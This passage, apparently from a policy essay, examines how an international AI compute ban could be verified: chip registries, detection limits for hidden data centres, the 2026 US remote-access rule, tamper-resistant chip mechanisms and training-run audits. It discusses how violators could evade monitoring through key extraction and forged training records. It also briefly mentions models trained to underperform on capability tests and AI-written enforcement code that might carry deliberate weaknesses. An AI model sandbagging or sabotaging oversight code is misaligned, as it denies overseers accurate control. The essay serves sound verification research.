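Scher and Thiergart propose locating each chip once and then keeping it under observation. Monitors would locate a new chip at the factory and follow it from stage to stage, as in MIRI's draft, until a declared data centre installs it. If a chip passes one stage and never reaches the next, inspectors can tell from the records roughly where to look.

For chips already in use, owners report the locations, and inspectors visit to count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none are removed. Inspectors could start immediately if governments let them in. Chips that report their own location could reduce the need for visits, but they would probably need better protection against tampering.

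Koopmanschap and Barten also propose that authorities refuse by default to let chips or chip-making equipment leave the monitored system. They think this and MIRI's halt to production at untracked fabs would be sufficient for new chips with today's supply chain. They expect chip tracking to keep working even if the compute limit is lowered, but concede that a lower limit makes theft in transit more useful. If a violation takes 100,000 chips, a thief has to divert a conspicuous number of shipments. Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, four stolen servers would be enough for a forbidden run lasting a year.

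Scher and Thiergart would monitor both data centres and chips, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable, even though chips are much smaller. They think secret data centres may be hard to detect, whereas the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Chips are also closer to the activity that a treaty would regulate, since data centres are used for many things besides AI. And new training methods increasingly allow many data centres to work as one, so the size of a single building is a weaker guide to what its owner can train.

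They also point out that a registry needs fewer governments to cooperate if AI chips are concentrated in fewer countries, for example because of export controls. But countries that cannot buy the chips have less reason to support the registry and more reason to build fabs outside it.

### The chips already sold

A registry that starts at the factory doesn't cover chips that left the factory before the registry began. To estimate how many there are, Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them (78%) to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

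A chip's owner may be known even when its location is not. Epoch also catalogues large data centres, using permits, company documents and satellite images. The sites it has identified hold only 15% of the chips, or about 3 million. Epoch looked only for sites large and visible enough to confirm from public sources, so a government with legal powers should do much better. It could order every known owner to declare its chips, and inspectors could check the declarations against sales records.

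The harder cases are chips with no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. They use this figure, which is a judgement rather than a count, as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. It isn't very reassuring, because on the assumptions in MIRI's draft, a cluster of a million H100s could perform 10²⁷ FLOP, the loosest training limit in the proposed bans, in 12 days. But a cluster of that size would be extremely hard to hide, so a smaller one is the more realistic worry.

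### How small a hidden site can be

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a violation has to become before each method of enforcing a treaty stops working, which they call the enforcement breaking point. For hidden data centres, they drew on published evidence about buildings, cooling and electricity use rather than searching for sites themselves.

Satellite images can reveal large data centres by their cooling equipment. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors. The table shows how this equipment differs at smaller sites.

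| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Other buildings with such equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | cooling towers: 43% of US commercial buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of smaller ones |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, medium-sized offices |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

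A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 m² of floor space, so it stands out as a small building with as much cooling as a very large one. A site with 1,000 has chillers like a hospital's. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container, and nothing on the outside distinguishes it.

In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a classifier that identifies data centres from satellite images, and its results provide some evidence for this. It found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). Four misses are too few to show the exact capacity below which detection fails. The detection rate also doesn't measure how often the classifier mistook an ordinary building for a data centre, and false alarms would matter a great deal in a search of a whole country. Still, the results fit what one would expect from the cooling equipment.

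Electricity records have the same problem. A utility can see a constant load of 10 MW, but Pilz and Heim estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than that. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also use power around the clock. The American government has identified 137 such mines in the United States. A data centre drawing 0.1 MW blends in with millions of ordinary commercial customers. Inspectors would also need the utilities' cooperation, which a government hiding something could block.

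Other methods help mainly once inspectors suspect a particular site. Aircraft can take much sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can close its airspace to them. Instruments that pick up vibration or noise from cooling machinery can help confirm that an underground site is active, but someone has to place them nearby. Internet traffic reveals little, because most of the communication in a training run stays inside the data centre. Several weak signals together can justify a visit even if none would alone, as when a small building has both unusual cooling and an unusual electricity bill.

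Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them, but that detection weakens sharply below that size. If operators do try to hide their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Scher and colleagues were somewhat more optimistic, expecting sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find.

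The difference affects where a ban could set its limit. On the assumptions in MIRI's draft, a site with 10,000 H100s, just small enough to escape detection, could perform about 3×10²⁶ FLOP in a year. That is 300 times MIRI's training limit and 30 times the limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. The site would need more than three years to reach the 10²⁷ FLOP that the two loosest bans forbid. Searching for buildings could therefore support a loose ban, but it falls far short of what a strict one would need.

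The breaking point of 10,000 is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it rests on one piece of open research, which shows that sites of that size can be detected but not that smaller ones can't. A better-funded search might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. On the other hand, the study examines deliberate concealment only briefly. It also doesn't cover what response to a discovery would deter governments from hiding sites.

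Koopmanschap and Barten's view that detection will be the first task to fail has another weakness. They largely assume that tracking new chips and monitoring declared sites would work, mainly because governments can fall back on a complete halt. If governments were unwilling to order a halt, those two tasks might fail before detection does.

### Training across many small sites

Inspectors looking for one large site could miss distributed training, which spreads a single run across several much smaller clusters linked, for instance, over the internet. Scher and Thiergart expect a ban to encourage this. Without restrictions, developers have good reason to train in a few very large data centres, but under a ban, a violator might accept a slower, more expensive method to stay hidden. Scher and Thiergart worry about groups of perhaps 5,000 chips working together, and conclude that inspectors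 may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

In a 2026 paper, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Robi Rahman of MIRI's Technical Governance Team estimates how much this method would cost. He uses published machine-learning experiments to simulate distributed training and test whether someone could train a large model on clusters too small for regulators to track. According to MIRI's summary, such a project could pass 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest threshold in current regulation, with less than $4 billion of hardware, and lower thresholds for less money. Rahman judges that these costs would be unappealing but not prohibitive for someone determined to build frontier AI.

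This is a simulation, and a real project on that scale might run into problems that smaller experiments do not reveal. But even a rough figure helps show who could do it. A large company or a government might be able to spend $4 billion unnoticed, but a university or a criminal group could not. MIRI is mainly worried about governments, so the high cost does little to reduce the threat.

The number of chips is a more useful clue. At the price in MIRI's draft, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, $4 billion would buy at most 128,000 chips. Spreading them over many buildings makes each building harder to find but does not change the total, and a registry would cover the chips wherever they are. If every new chip were registered at the factory, a buyer would struggle to divert that many. Until such a registry exists, 128,000 chips would be only about an eighth of the million that Koopmanschap and Barten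 could not account for.

Rahman therefore recommends chip tracking, limits on how much hardware anyone may keep unregistered, and whistleblower programmes. A lower limit on unregistered hardware forces a violator to use more sites, which adds cost and gives more people a chance to notice. But it also brings more harmless owners under regulation, and distributed training becomes cheaper as the compute needed for a violation falls. The strongest argument for Scher and Thiergart's choice seems to be that a count of chips can reveal that too many are missing, even when a search for suspicious buildings would fail because no single building is suspicious.

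### The American rule on rented chips

An accurate registry of chip locations may still not show who is using the chips. Exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China, even if those companies operate elsewhere, according to guidance from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026). The rules on renting were less clear. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies. A chip could stay in the building named on its export papers and still train a model for a company that could not legally buy it.

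On 19 November 2026, BIS published an interim final rule to close this gap. The rule took effect at once, while the bureau continued to accept comments. As Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that offers certain foreign companies more than a set amount of computing power. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

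The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). To calculate a chip's TPP, the bureau multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. For an H100 that gives 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. TechCrunch put the figure at about 750, according to UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*.

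TPP measures speed, so the rule limits how much computing power a customer can rent at one time without a licence, but not the total used in training. On the assumptions in MIRI's draft, 750 H100s would perform about 2.3×10²⁵ FLOP in a year, which is more than twice the European Union's threshold for systemic risk and 23 times the threshold for MIRI's proposed ban. The rule was not meant to keep AI below a fixed level of danger. It leaves American companies free to train whatever they like, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, had made it easier to sell H200s directly to China by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

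The rule's methods are more relevant to a ban than its purpose is. It adds up computing power across "linked data centers", separate sites networked to operate as a single resource, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by splitting its chips between buildings. The exporter must ask the data centre for information about its customers and their owners. According to Holland & Knight, if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the bureau will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use.

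The obligations also continue after the sale. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that later starts renting more than the threshold to a restricted company needs permission, even if its chips arrived lawfully. Data centres already doing so when the rule appeared have 90 days to get a licence. Computing used only to recommend products or content to customers is exempt, but requires a filing with the bureau.

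A separate part of the rule comes close to a registry. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to a company headquartered in the United States. They must report these exempt sales every month, listing the parties, destination, product, number of chips and computing power per chip. The rule also uses the narrow point in the supply chain by requiring fabs and packaging companies to have a licence to transfer certain advanced chips, unless the bureau recognises the designer as approved or authorised.

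This is still a long way from what a ban would need. The monthly reports record transactions, so they do not show whether a chip later moved, and they cover only some sales to some countries. Private exporters must do most of the checking, relying on information from data centres that want to buy chips. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a broader system that required licences worldwide, which the government had said it would not enforce.

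Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had advised companies that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, and had supported a bill that would have extended its powers. The bureau now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered such rentals. If the bureau is wrong about its authority, the United States may need a new law to control the use of chips as well as their sale.

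Host countries could fill some of the gaps. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use. Inspectors could compare the two, since a site that uses far more power than its declared chips need may have undeclared ones.

### No crude substitute for the search

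The cruder forms of enforcement, switching off data centres and halting production, do not affect existing chips in unknown locations. Without an effective registry and some way to find older chips, a strict ban would bind only the owners who chose to comply. This is less of a problem for current laws, because they mostly impose duties on companies that release or sell their models and so have to make themselves known.

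Much of the remedy is administrative, and governments already know how to keep registers, issue licences and inspect factories. They could start tracking new chips with little research. Researchers still have to work out what the registry should include as chip designs change, how efficiently clusters in different places can train a model, and how small a site inspectors can find by combining several methods. None of this needs progress in alignment, because a cooling tower or a missing shipment is equally good evidence of undeclared chips whether or not the model running on them is aligned.

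Even a negative result could be useful. Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether better methods can find smaller sites or whether every method fails below some size. If that size turned out to be around 1,000 H100s, negotiators would know that searches could not verify MIRI's limit of 16, and that they must either choose a higher limit or rely on records that track chips from the factory.

Those records become less complete the longer governments wait. *The Closing Window*, a 2026 paper by MIRI's Peter Barnett, warns that the spread of AI hardware could eventually make restrictions unworkable and recommends tracking existing and new chips now. This makes sense even for a government undecided about a ban, because inspectors might later have to find every chip sold without a record.

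## Chips that report their location or limit their own use

A registry records where a chip was at the last check, but the chip's owner can move it, sell it or rent it out before the next one. Engineers could partly solve this problem with chips that prove their identity, reveal their approximate location, or stop working unless a regulator permits their use. Some of these features are already on sale, while others exist only as designs. They differ mainly in how hard they are to defeat, and smugglers, large companies and governments would have very different resources for defeating them.

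### Proving which chip is answering

All the designs rely on attestation, a signed statement by a device about its identity, state or location. The manufacturer puts a secret number, the private key, inside the chip and keeps a record of a matching public key. Only a device that holds the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. A check has four steps:

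1. The verifier sends the chip a challenge, a random number it has never used before.
2. The chip combines the challenge with facts about itself, such as its serial number and the version of its firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls the hardware).
3. The chip signs the result with its private key and sends it back.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the public key on record.

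Because the challenge is new each time, an owner can't replay an old reply. But the signature proves only that the reply came from something that holds the key. If an attacker extracts the key, a cheap computer can answer every challenge from the declared address while the chip works in another country. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security issue for chips that report their own location. The facts in the reply are also only as reliable as the firmware that collects them.

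### Location from response time

A verifier can turn attestation into a location check by timing the reply. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method, which uses trusted "landmark" servers at known places to send the challenges. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms) and has to travel both ways. If a valid reply arrives after t milliseconds, the distance d to the chip in kilometres is therefore at most:

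d ≤ 200 × t / 2

If a chip's reply arrives after 10 ms, the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 ms to answer a server there. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem much nearer. A verifier should make one allowance, for radio links, because signals travel through air at about 300 km per ms. If an opponent could build such a link, a 10 ms reply shows only that the chip is within 1,500 km.

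The check is less precise on ordinary networks because cables seldom run straight and routers add delays. If the cable is twice as long as the straight line, an honest chip 500 km away takes 10 ms to reply, and the verifier can establish only that it is within 1,000 km. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but it is less useful near a border. Hanoi is only about 130 km from China, so a server in the city would need to receive a reply within 1.3 ms to rule out that the chip is in China.

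Recent Nvidia chips can already attest to their identity, and Transformer reports a successful demonstration of timed checks with H100s. These checks suit the usual smuggling route, in which a shell company legally imports chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Some of these shipments contain 10,000 chips. Once in China, the chips would either respond to the checks too slowly or stop responding.

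Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that owners could route location signals through proxy networks or disable them. Proxies defeat checks based on internet addresses, but they don't help against a timed, signed reply, because relaying the challenge to a distant chip adds delay. Disabling the signal is a more serious problem. A chip that stops responding may be in China, broken or switched off, so a location rule also has to specify what happens to the owner of such a chip. Hoefer also points out that a location check can't show who is using a chip, a limitation it shares with a registry.

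### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read or change. Cloud customers use TEEs to protect their data on rented machines, and Nvidia offers the feature on its AI chips as "confidential computing".

When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. It then calculates a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded and includes this in an attestation. The customer compares the fingerprint with that of the program they agreed to run, and sends the key that unlocks their data or model only if the two match. A regulator could use the same procedure to confirm that an approved program for recording compute had run without changes. But the attestation covers only work inside the trusted execution environment, so the regulator would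 also need a way to stop the owner from running jobs outside it.

A TEE is secure only if its key stays secret and the manufacturer's firmware has no flaw that an attacker can exploit. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that components such as TEEs would become much more attractive targets if governments relied on them. Someone who breaks into a TEE today might expose one customer's data, but under a treaty they could hide a forbidden training run.

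TEEs need the least new development of the stronger designs because a basic version is already on the market. Large training runs are harder to cover. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) noted that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Making a TEE withstand a government that owns the building housing it is mostly a problem of physical protection and could take years.

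### Licences that run out

Offline licensing gives a chip a fixed allowance of work, after which it stops until the owner obtains more. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, turned this idea into a design that manufacturers could add to existing chips through a firmware update. The regulator issues a small signed file with the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The chip then follows a simple routine:

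1. When it starts, it looks for a licence that has its own identity, a valid signature and a higher number than any licence it has used before.
2. If there is none, it does no computing and displays an error message.
3. If there is one, it permanently records the licence number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

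Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week. An H100 at full speed would perform roughly 6×10²⁰ FLOP in that time. Reaching MIRI's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore take about 1,700 such licences. A regulator that rations licences can limit the total work a group of chips does. But the meter only counts cycles, so it can't show whether the owner used them for one forbidden training run or for thousands of permitted jobs.

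An owner could try to reinstall older firmware that has no meter, so the chip needs a permanent record of the oldest version it may accept. If the manufacturer releases a version with a security flaw, owners can keep using it on any chip they have not updated. An attacker might interfere with the meter's wiring, or steal the regulator's private key and use it to sign licences. Petrie suggests using several meters that check one another and requiring several regulators to sign each licence.

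A chip's spare memory affects how quickly a regulator could act. Petrie thinks a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits in the permanent memory that can record used licences. If a chip has 50 spare bits, uses one per licence and lasts five years, each licence has to last about five weeks. In an emergency, the regulator might have to wait that long for the chips to stop, or longer if their owners had saved up licences. Chips could instead request fresh permission each time they start, which avoids the memory problem but makes the system more complex.

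A firmware update can't protect against someone who physically alters the chip. Petrie argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. That is less reassuring under MIRI's limit, which 32 H100s are enough to break, because a government laboratory could afford to alter that many chips one at a time.

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. At best, manufacturers could deploy it within 12 months. A more secure version built into new hardware would take two to four years. These estimates are rough because manufacturers publish few details. Public documents suggest that the H100 already has the necessary security features, but the plan depends on manufacturers' cooperation.

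### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a more ambitious device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG). It puts the AI chip and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a second, general-purpose processor, called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, so it can record the chip's work and sign statements about it. Guarantee processors in different enclosures can combine their records, so a country could prove that it had trained a model with fewer than a given number of FLOP without revealing the exact number, the data or the code.

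The device can also enforce rules. It might block a training run above some limit unless the owner has a current licence, or prevent a finished model from leaving an approved group of chips. Depending on how the device is configured, the owner alone, one government or a group of states could set these rules. The guarantee processor would need regular firmware updates, perhaps every three months, and would block the AI chip if the owner failed to install one.

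The enclosure protects all this from an attacker who has tools and time. If its sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its secrets, including the private key, and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. This mechanism is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also considers cheaper enclosures that only show signs of tampering, and enclosures whose physical irregularities generate the key, so opening one corrupts the key. An enclosure could surround anything from one chip to a rack or more.

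AI chips are difficult to seal against tampering because they produce a lot of heat and exchange data with neighbouring chips at very high speed. The enclosure has to let coolant and cables through without giving an attacker a way in. Reuel and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, especially at a price suitable for mass production. Engineers have many techniques for protecting other hardware but have not yet tested them extensively on AI training chips.

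States would also have to trust that no manufacturer had hidden a weakness in the device. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues therefore propose publishing the whole design, monitoring the factories, and having experts take sample devices apart to compare them with the published plans.

FlexHEGs are still a proposal. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues are confident some version is feasible but expect that very high physical security and sophisticated verification could take several years. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. The two estimates are compatible if the first version is less secure. That version might use a modified network card as the guarantee processor for a whole server and rely on locks, seals and cameras.

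### What each design would stop

The table sets out my assessment of these designs against three opponents, with the published estimates of how soon they could be ready.

| Design | Smuggler | Company | Hostile state | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed location check | reveals that chips have moved or gone silent | confirms the declared site but not the use | fails if the state extracts keys | demonstrated on H100s |
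| Trusted execution environment | protects the key, but does not stop the chip working | can prove which software ran | existing chips may not be secure enough | on sale |
| Offline licence in firmware | makes stolen chips useless once licences run out | limits total use | fails against physical attacks on a few chips | 12 months at best |
| Offline licence in hardware | as above, but harder to bypass | as above | depends on tamper protection | 2–4 years |
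| FlexHEG | can disable chips outside approved places | can prove or enforce detailed rules | designed to resist one, but unproven | under 2 years for one version, several for the full design |

A smuggler is the easiest of these opponents to counter, because stolen or diverted chips lose their value if many of them stop working. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends firmware features as a supplement to export controls, to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, and does not expect perfect security. A company has more skill and money, but also staff who might report it and a business that a regulator can fine or close. A hostile state can keep inspectors out and spend years on a single chip, and it is the opponent that matters most for an international ban.

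### Tracking in American law and in Nvidia's software

So far, lawmakers and manufacturers have focused on location. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, which would also require manufacturers to report credible information about diverted chips. By November 2026, the Senate had included the bill in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

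In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland cites unnamed sources who said that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to keep the measure in the final defence bill. At that point, congressional leaders had not released the final text and Congress had not passed the bill, although it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland describes the measure as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. A manufacturer might be able to satisfy an inventory rule with periodic counts, which are much weaker evidence than timed, signed replies.

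Nvidia already has a tracking system, Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a small open-source program on their servers. The program sends data on each chip's condition and use to a cloud service that Nvidia runs (NVIDIA, 2026). The main purpose is to help operators find faults and idle chips. The program can also report location, which Nvidia estimates from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

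On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence system. These customers would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) audits them. The system covered more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of Epoch AI's worldwide count. Nvidia gave no start date and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply.

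Fleet Intelligence also provides weaker evidence for older chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence works with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but offers cryptographic attestation only on the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. An operator who controls the server might be able to falsify the readings from Hopper chips.

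Nvidia says it will continue to visit customers' sites, but it can inspect only where it is let in. At a Senate hearing in December, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under investigation, after some inspections of shipments were blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang added that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed itself smuggled chips. A customer who can turn away an inspector can also switch off a monitoring program, so both methods rely largely on the threat of losing future supplies.

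### Back doors, lost sales and the power to switch chips off

Hoefer warns that a tracking feature would be a security weakness because it could be manipulated and could reveal the location of sensitive sites. The risk depends on the design. A timed reply needs no satellite receiver or beacon, and it can reveal a general area without an address. Nvidia made the Fleet Intelligence program open to inspection and gave it no ability to disable a chip. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs interprets this as a way to prevent fears of back doors. Offline licences cannot offer the same reassurance, because their purpose is to disable the chip.

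Buyers who distrust American chips may buy from other countries instead. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the chip bills with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He notes that the Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. He also quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association, which calls the proposed security mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

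The satellite precedent is a good reason for caution, but Huawei's growth came before any tracking mandate, so it isn't evidence of what a mandate would do. Petrie suggests that licences could even increase sales, by letting manufacturers supply customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. An international ban raises a different problem, because it would have to cover Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's, and each government would need to trust features built by the other side's companies. This need for trust is a strong reason to prefer published designs, even if manufacturers would rather keep theirs secret.

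Whoever controls the licences could use them for other purposes, such as punishing a rival country or a company they dislike. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling compute could lead to serious abuse. They suggest either requiring several major states to approve every rule or using the devices only for verification, which would give governments no new power to coerce anyone.

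Shared control works better for imposing new rules than for renewing licences. If a new restriction needs the agreement of several states, no single state can impose it. But if a licence needs all their signatures, any one of them can shut down the chips by refusing to sign. Petrie mentions accepting signatures from two-thirds of the regulators, which prevents a single veto but still lets more than a third of them stop everyone's work. Designers therefore have to choose whether chips keep running when states disagree, which protects their owners from political pressure, or stop, which protects the ban.

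Another obstacle is that features built into new chips don't cover the millions already in use. Firmware updates and add-on processors could cover many of these. Petrie suggests governments could require owners to update, or make updating a condition of future purchases. This would work for declared data centres, whose owners want to keep buying chips and can use attestation to prove they have updated. It would not reach the roughly one million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten could not account for. Someone hiding an older chip has no reason to install an update that could reveal or disable it.

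### Which rules depend on the hardware

Export controls could continue without any of these features, but smugglers could evade the controls more easily. Inspections and shutdowns could also enforce a ban wherever governments admit inspectors. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues accept that simpler methods might make flexHEGs unnecessary if the main states trusted each other enough. The hardware matters most when states want to keep using large numbers of chips but refuse to show each other their code, data or buildings. Without it, they might have to choose between accepting unverified promises and switching the chips off.

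Timing a signal or counting clock cycles requires no progress in alignment, but some of the more ambitious rules for flexHEGs might. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest that a device could test a model during training and stop the run if the model became too capable. However, they call making such tests reliable a very difficult open problem when developers may have trained the model to underperform.

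Their plan is also linked to alignment in a less obvious way, because they envisage advanced AI systems writing the software that verifies complex claims and other AI systems checking it for flaws. If nobody could make those systems reliable, the systems might introduce errors or deliberate weaknesses into the code meant to enforce the agreement. Human engineers could write and check simpler software, but development would be slower and the software would support fewer kinds of rules.

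## Checking what a known data centre is running

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. The same H100 can answer customers' questions and later help train a new model. MIRI's draft treaty would allow answering questions but might forbid the training. Inspectors could tell which was happening by reading the operator's code and watching every job, but operators would resist because their code, data and weights are trade secrets and, in some data centres, military secrets.

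### Snapshots, records and repeated runs

Much later work builds on a protocol from 2023 by Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). (Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) It has four steps:

1. From time to time, each chip takes a snapshot of the model weights in its memory and logs a hash of it, a short string that works like a fingerprint. Anyone who has the weights can recompute the hash, but nobody can recover the weights from it.
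2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights at intermediate stages.
3. An inspector picks chips at random, reads their logs and asks for the record of the run behind each snapshot.
4. The inspector re-runs short stretches of the training, starting from one saved copy of the weights, and checks that the next copy comes out as recorded.

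A developer who trained a forbidden model would have to forge a record that makes the run look smaller or different, because an honest record would reveal the training and refusing to supply one would itself be a violation. The re-runs are meant to expose the forgery, but Shavit left open how to make them reliable against a skilled forger. For example, the developer might search for fake data that would change the weights from one saved copy into the next. A short re-run on that data would then succeed even though the real training used different data.

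In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud explore ways to build a "Proof-of-Training-Data", their term for any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed tests for forged code and data among the open research problems. The protocol also needs firmware that the chip's owner cannot alter and a reliable registry of chips, so weaknesses in either also weaken the protocol.

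### How many checks are enough

An inspector can catch a large violation by checking a small sample. If a forbidden run takes up a share f of a site's chip time, the number n of random checks that will catch it with probability P is:

n = log(1 − P) / log(1 − f)

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days on H100s. A site with 10,000 chips has 3.65 million chip-days a year, so the run would use 0.8% of them. The inspector needs about 380 checks, roughly one a day, for a 95% chance of catching the run.

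These numbers hold only if every check that lands on the forbidden run recognises it. If a check recognises the run only with probability q, the inspector has to replace f with f × q. The table shows how many checks a year are needed for a 95% chance of catching the run of 29,000 chip-days.

| Chips at the site | Every check reliable | Half the checks miss | Nine in ten miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37 | 74 | 380 |
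| 10,000 | 380 | 750 | 3,800 |
| 100,000 | 3,800 | 7,500 | 38,000 |

Even a poor check can work if inspectors repeat it often enough and its misses are random. If an operator finds a disguise that defeats the check every time, repeating it doesn't help. A method's worst result against someone trying to deceive it therefore matters more than its average accuracy.

Random checks are also better at deterring violations than at stopping them. An operator who put all 10,000 chips on the forbidden run would finish it in about three days. Only about three of the year's 380 checks would fall on those days, and the inspector might not examine the logs until after the model was trained.

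### Six layers of evidence

No single check is likely to be reliable enough on its own. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and reviewed the existing proposals, then grouped the options into six layers:

- Security features inside the chips log what the chips do, for later confidential analysis.
- Network taps copy the data that passes between chips, so that analysts can compare it with the declared job.
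- Analogue sensors, such as power meters, show how much computing the site has done. A separate cluster, which both sides have secured, re-runs samples of the declared jobs, and the declared jobs have to add up to the sensors' total.
- Whistleblower programmes give staff a safe way to report violations.
- Inspectors interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
- Intelligence agencies gather their own evidence.

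In a full version, each layer could verify compliance on its own, but combining them helps because they fail in different ways. An operator who corrupts a chip's firmware can make it write false logs, but the power meter outside the chip still registers the extra power use. An operator who declares a forbidden run as something harmless may account for the power, but re-running the declared work could expose the false declaration. Both schemes also depend on engineers not reporting them.

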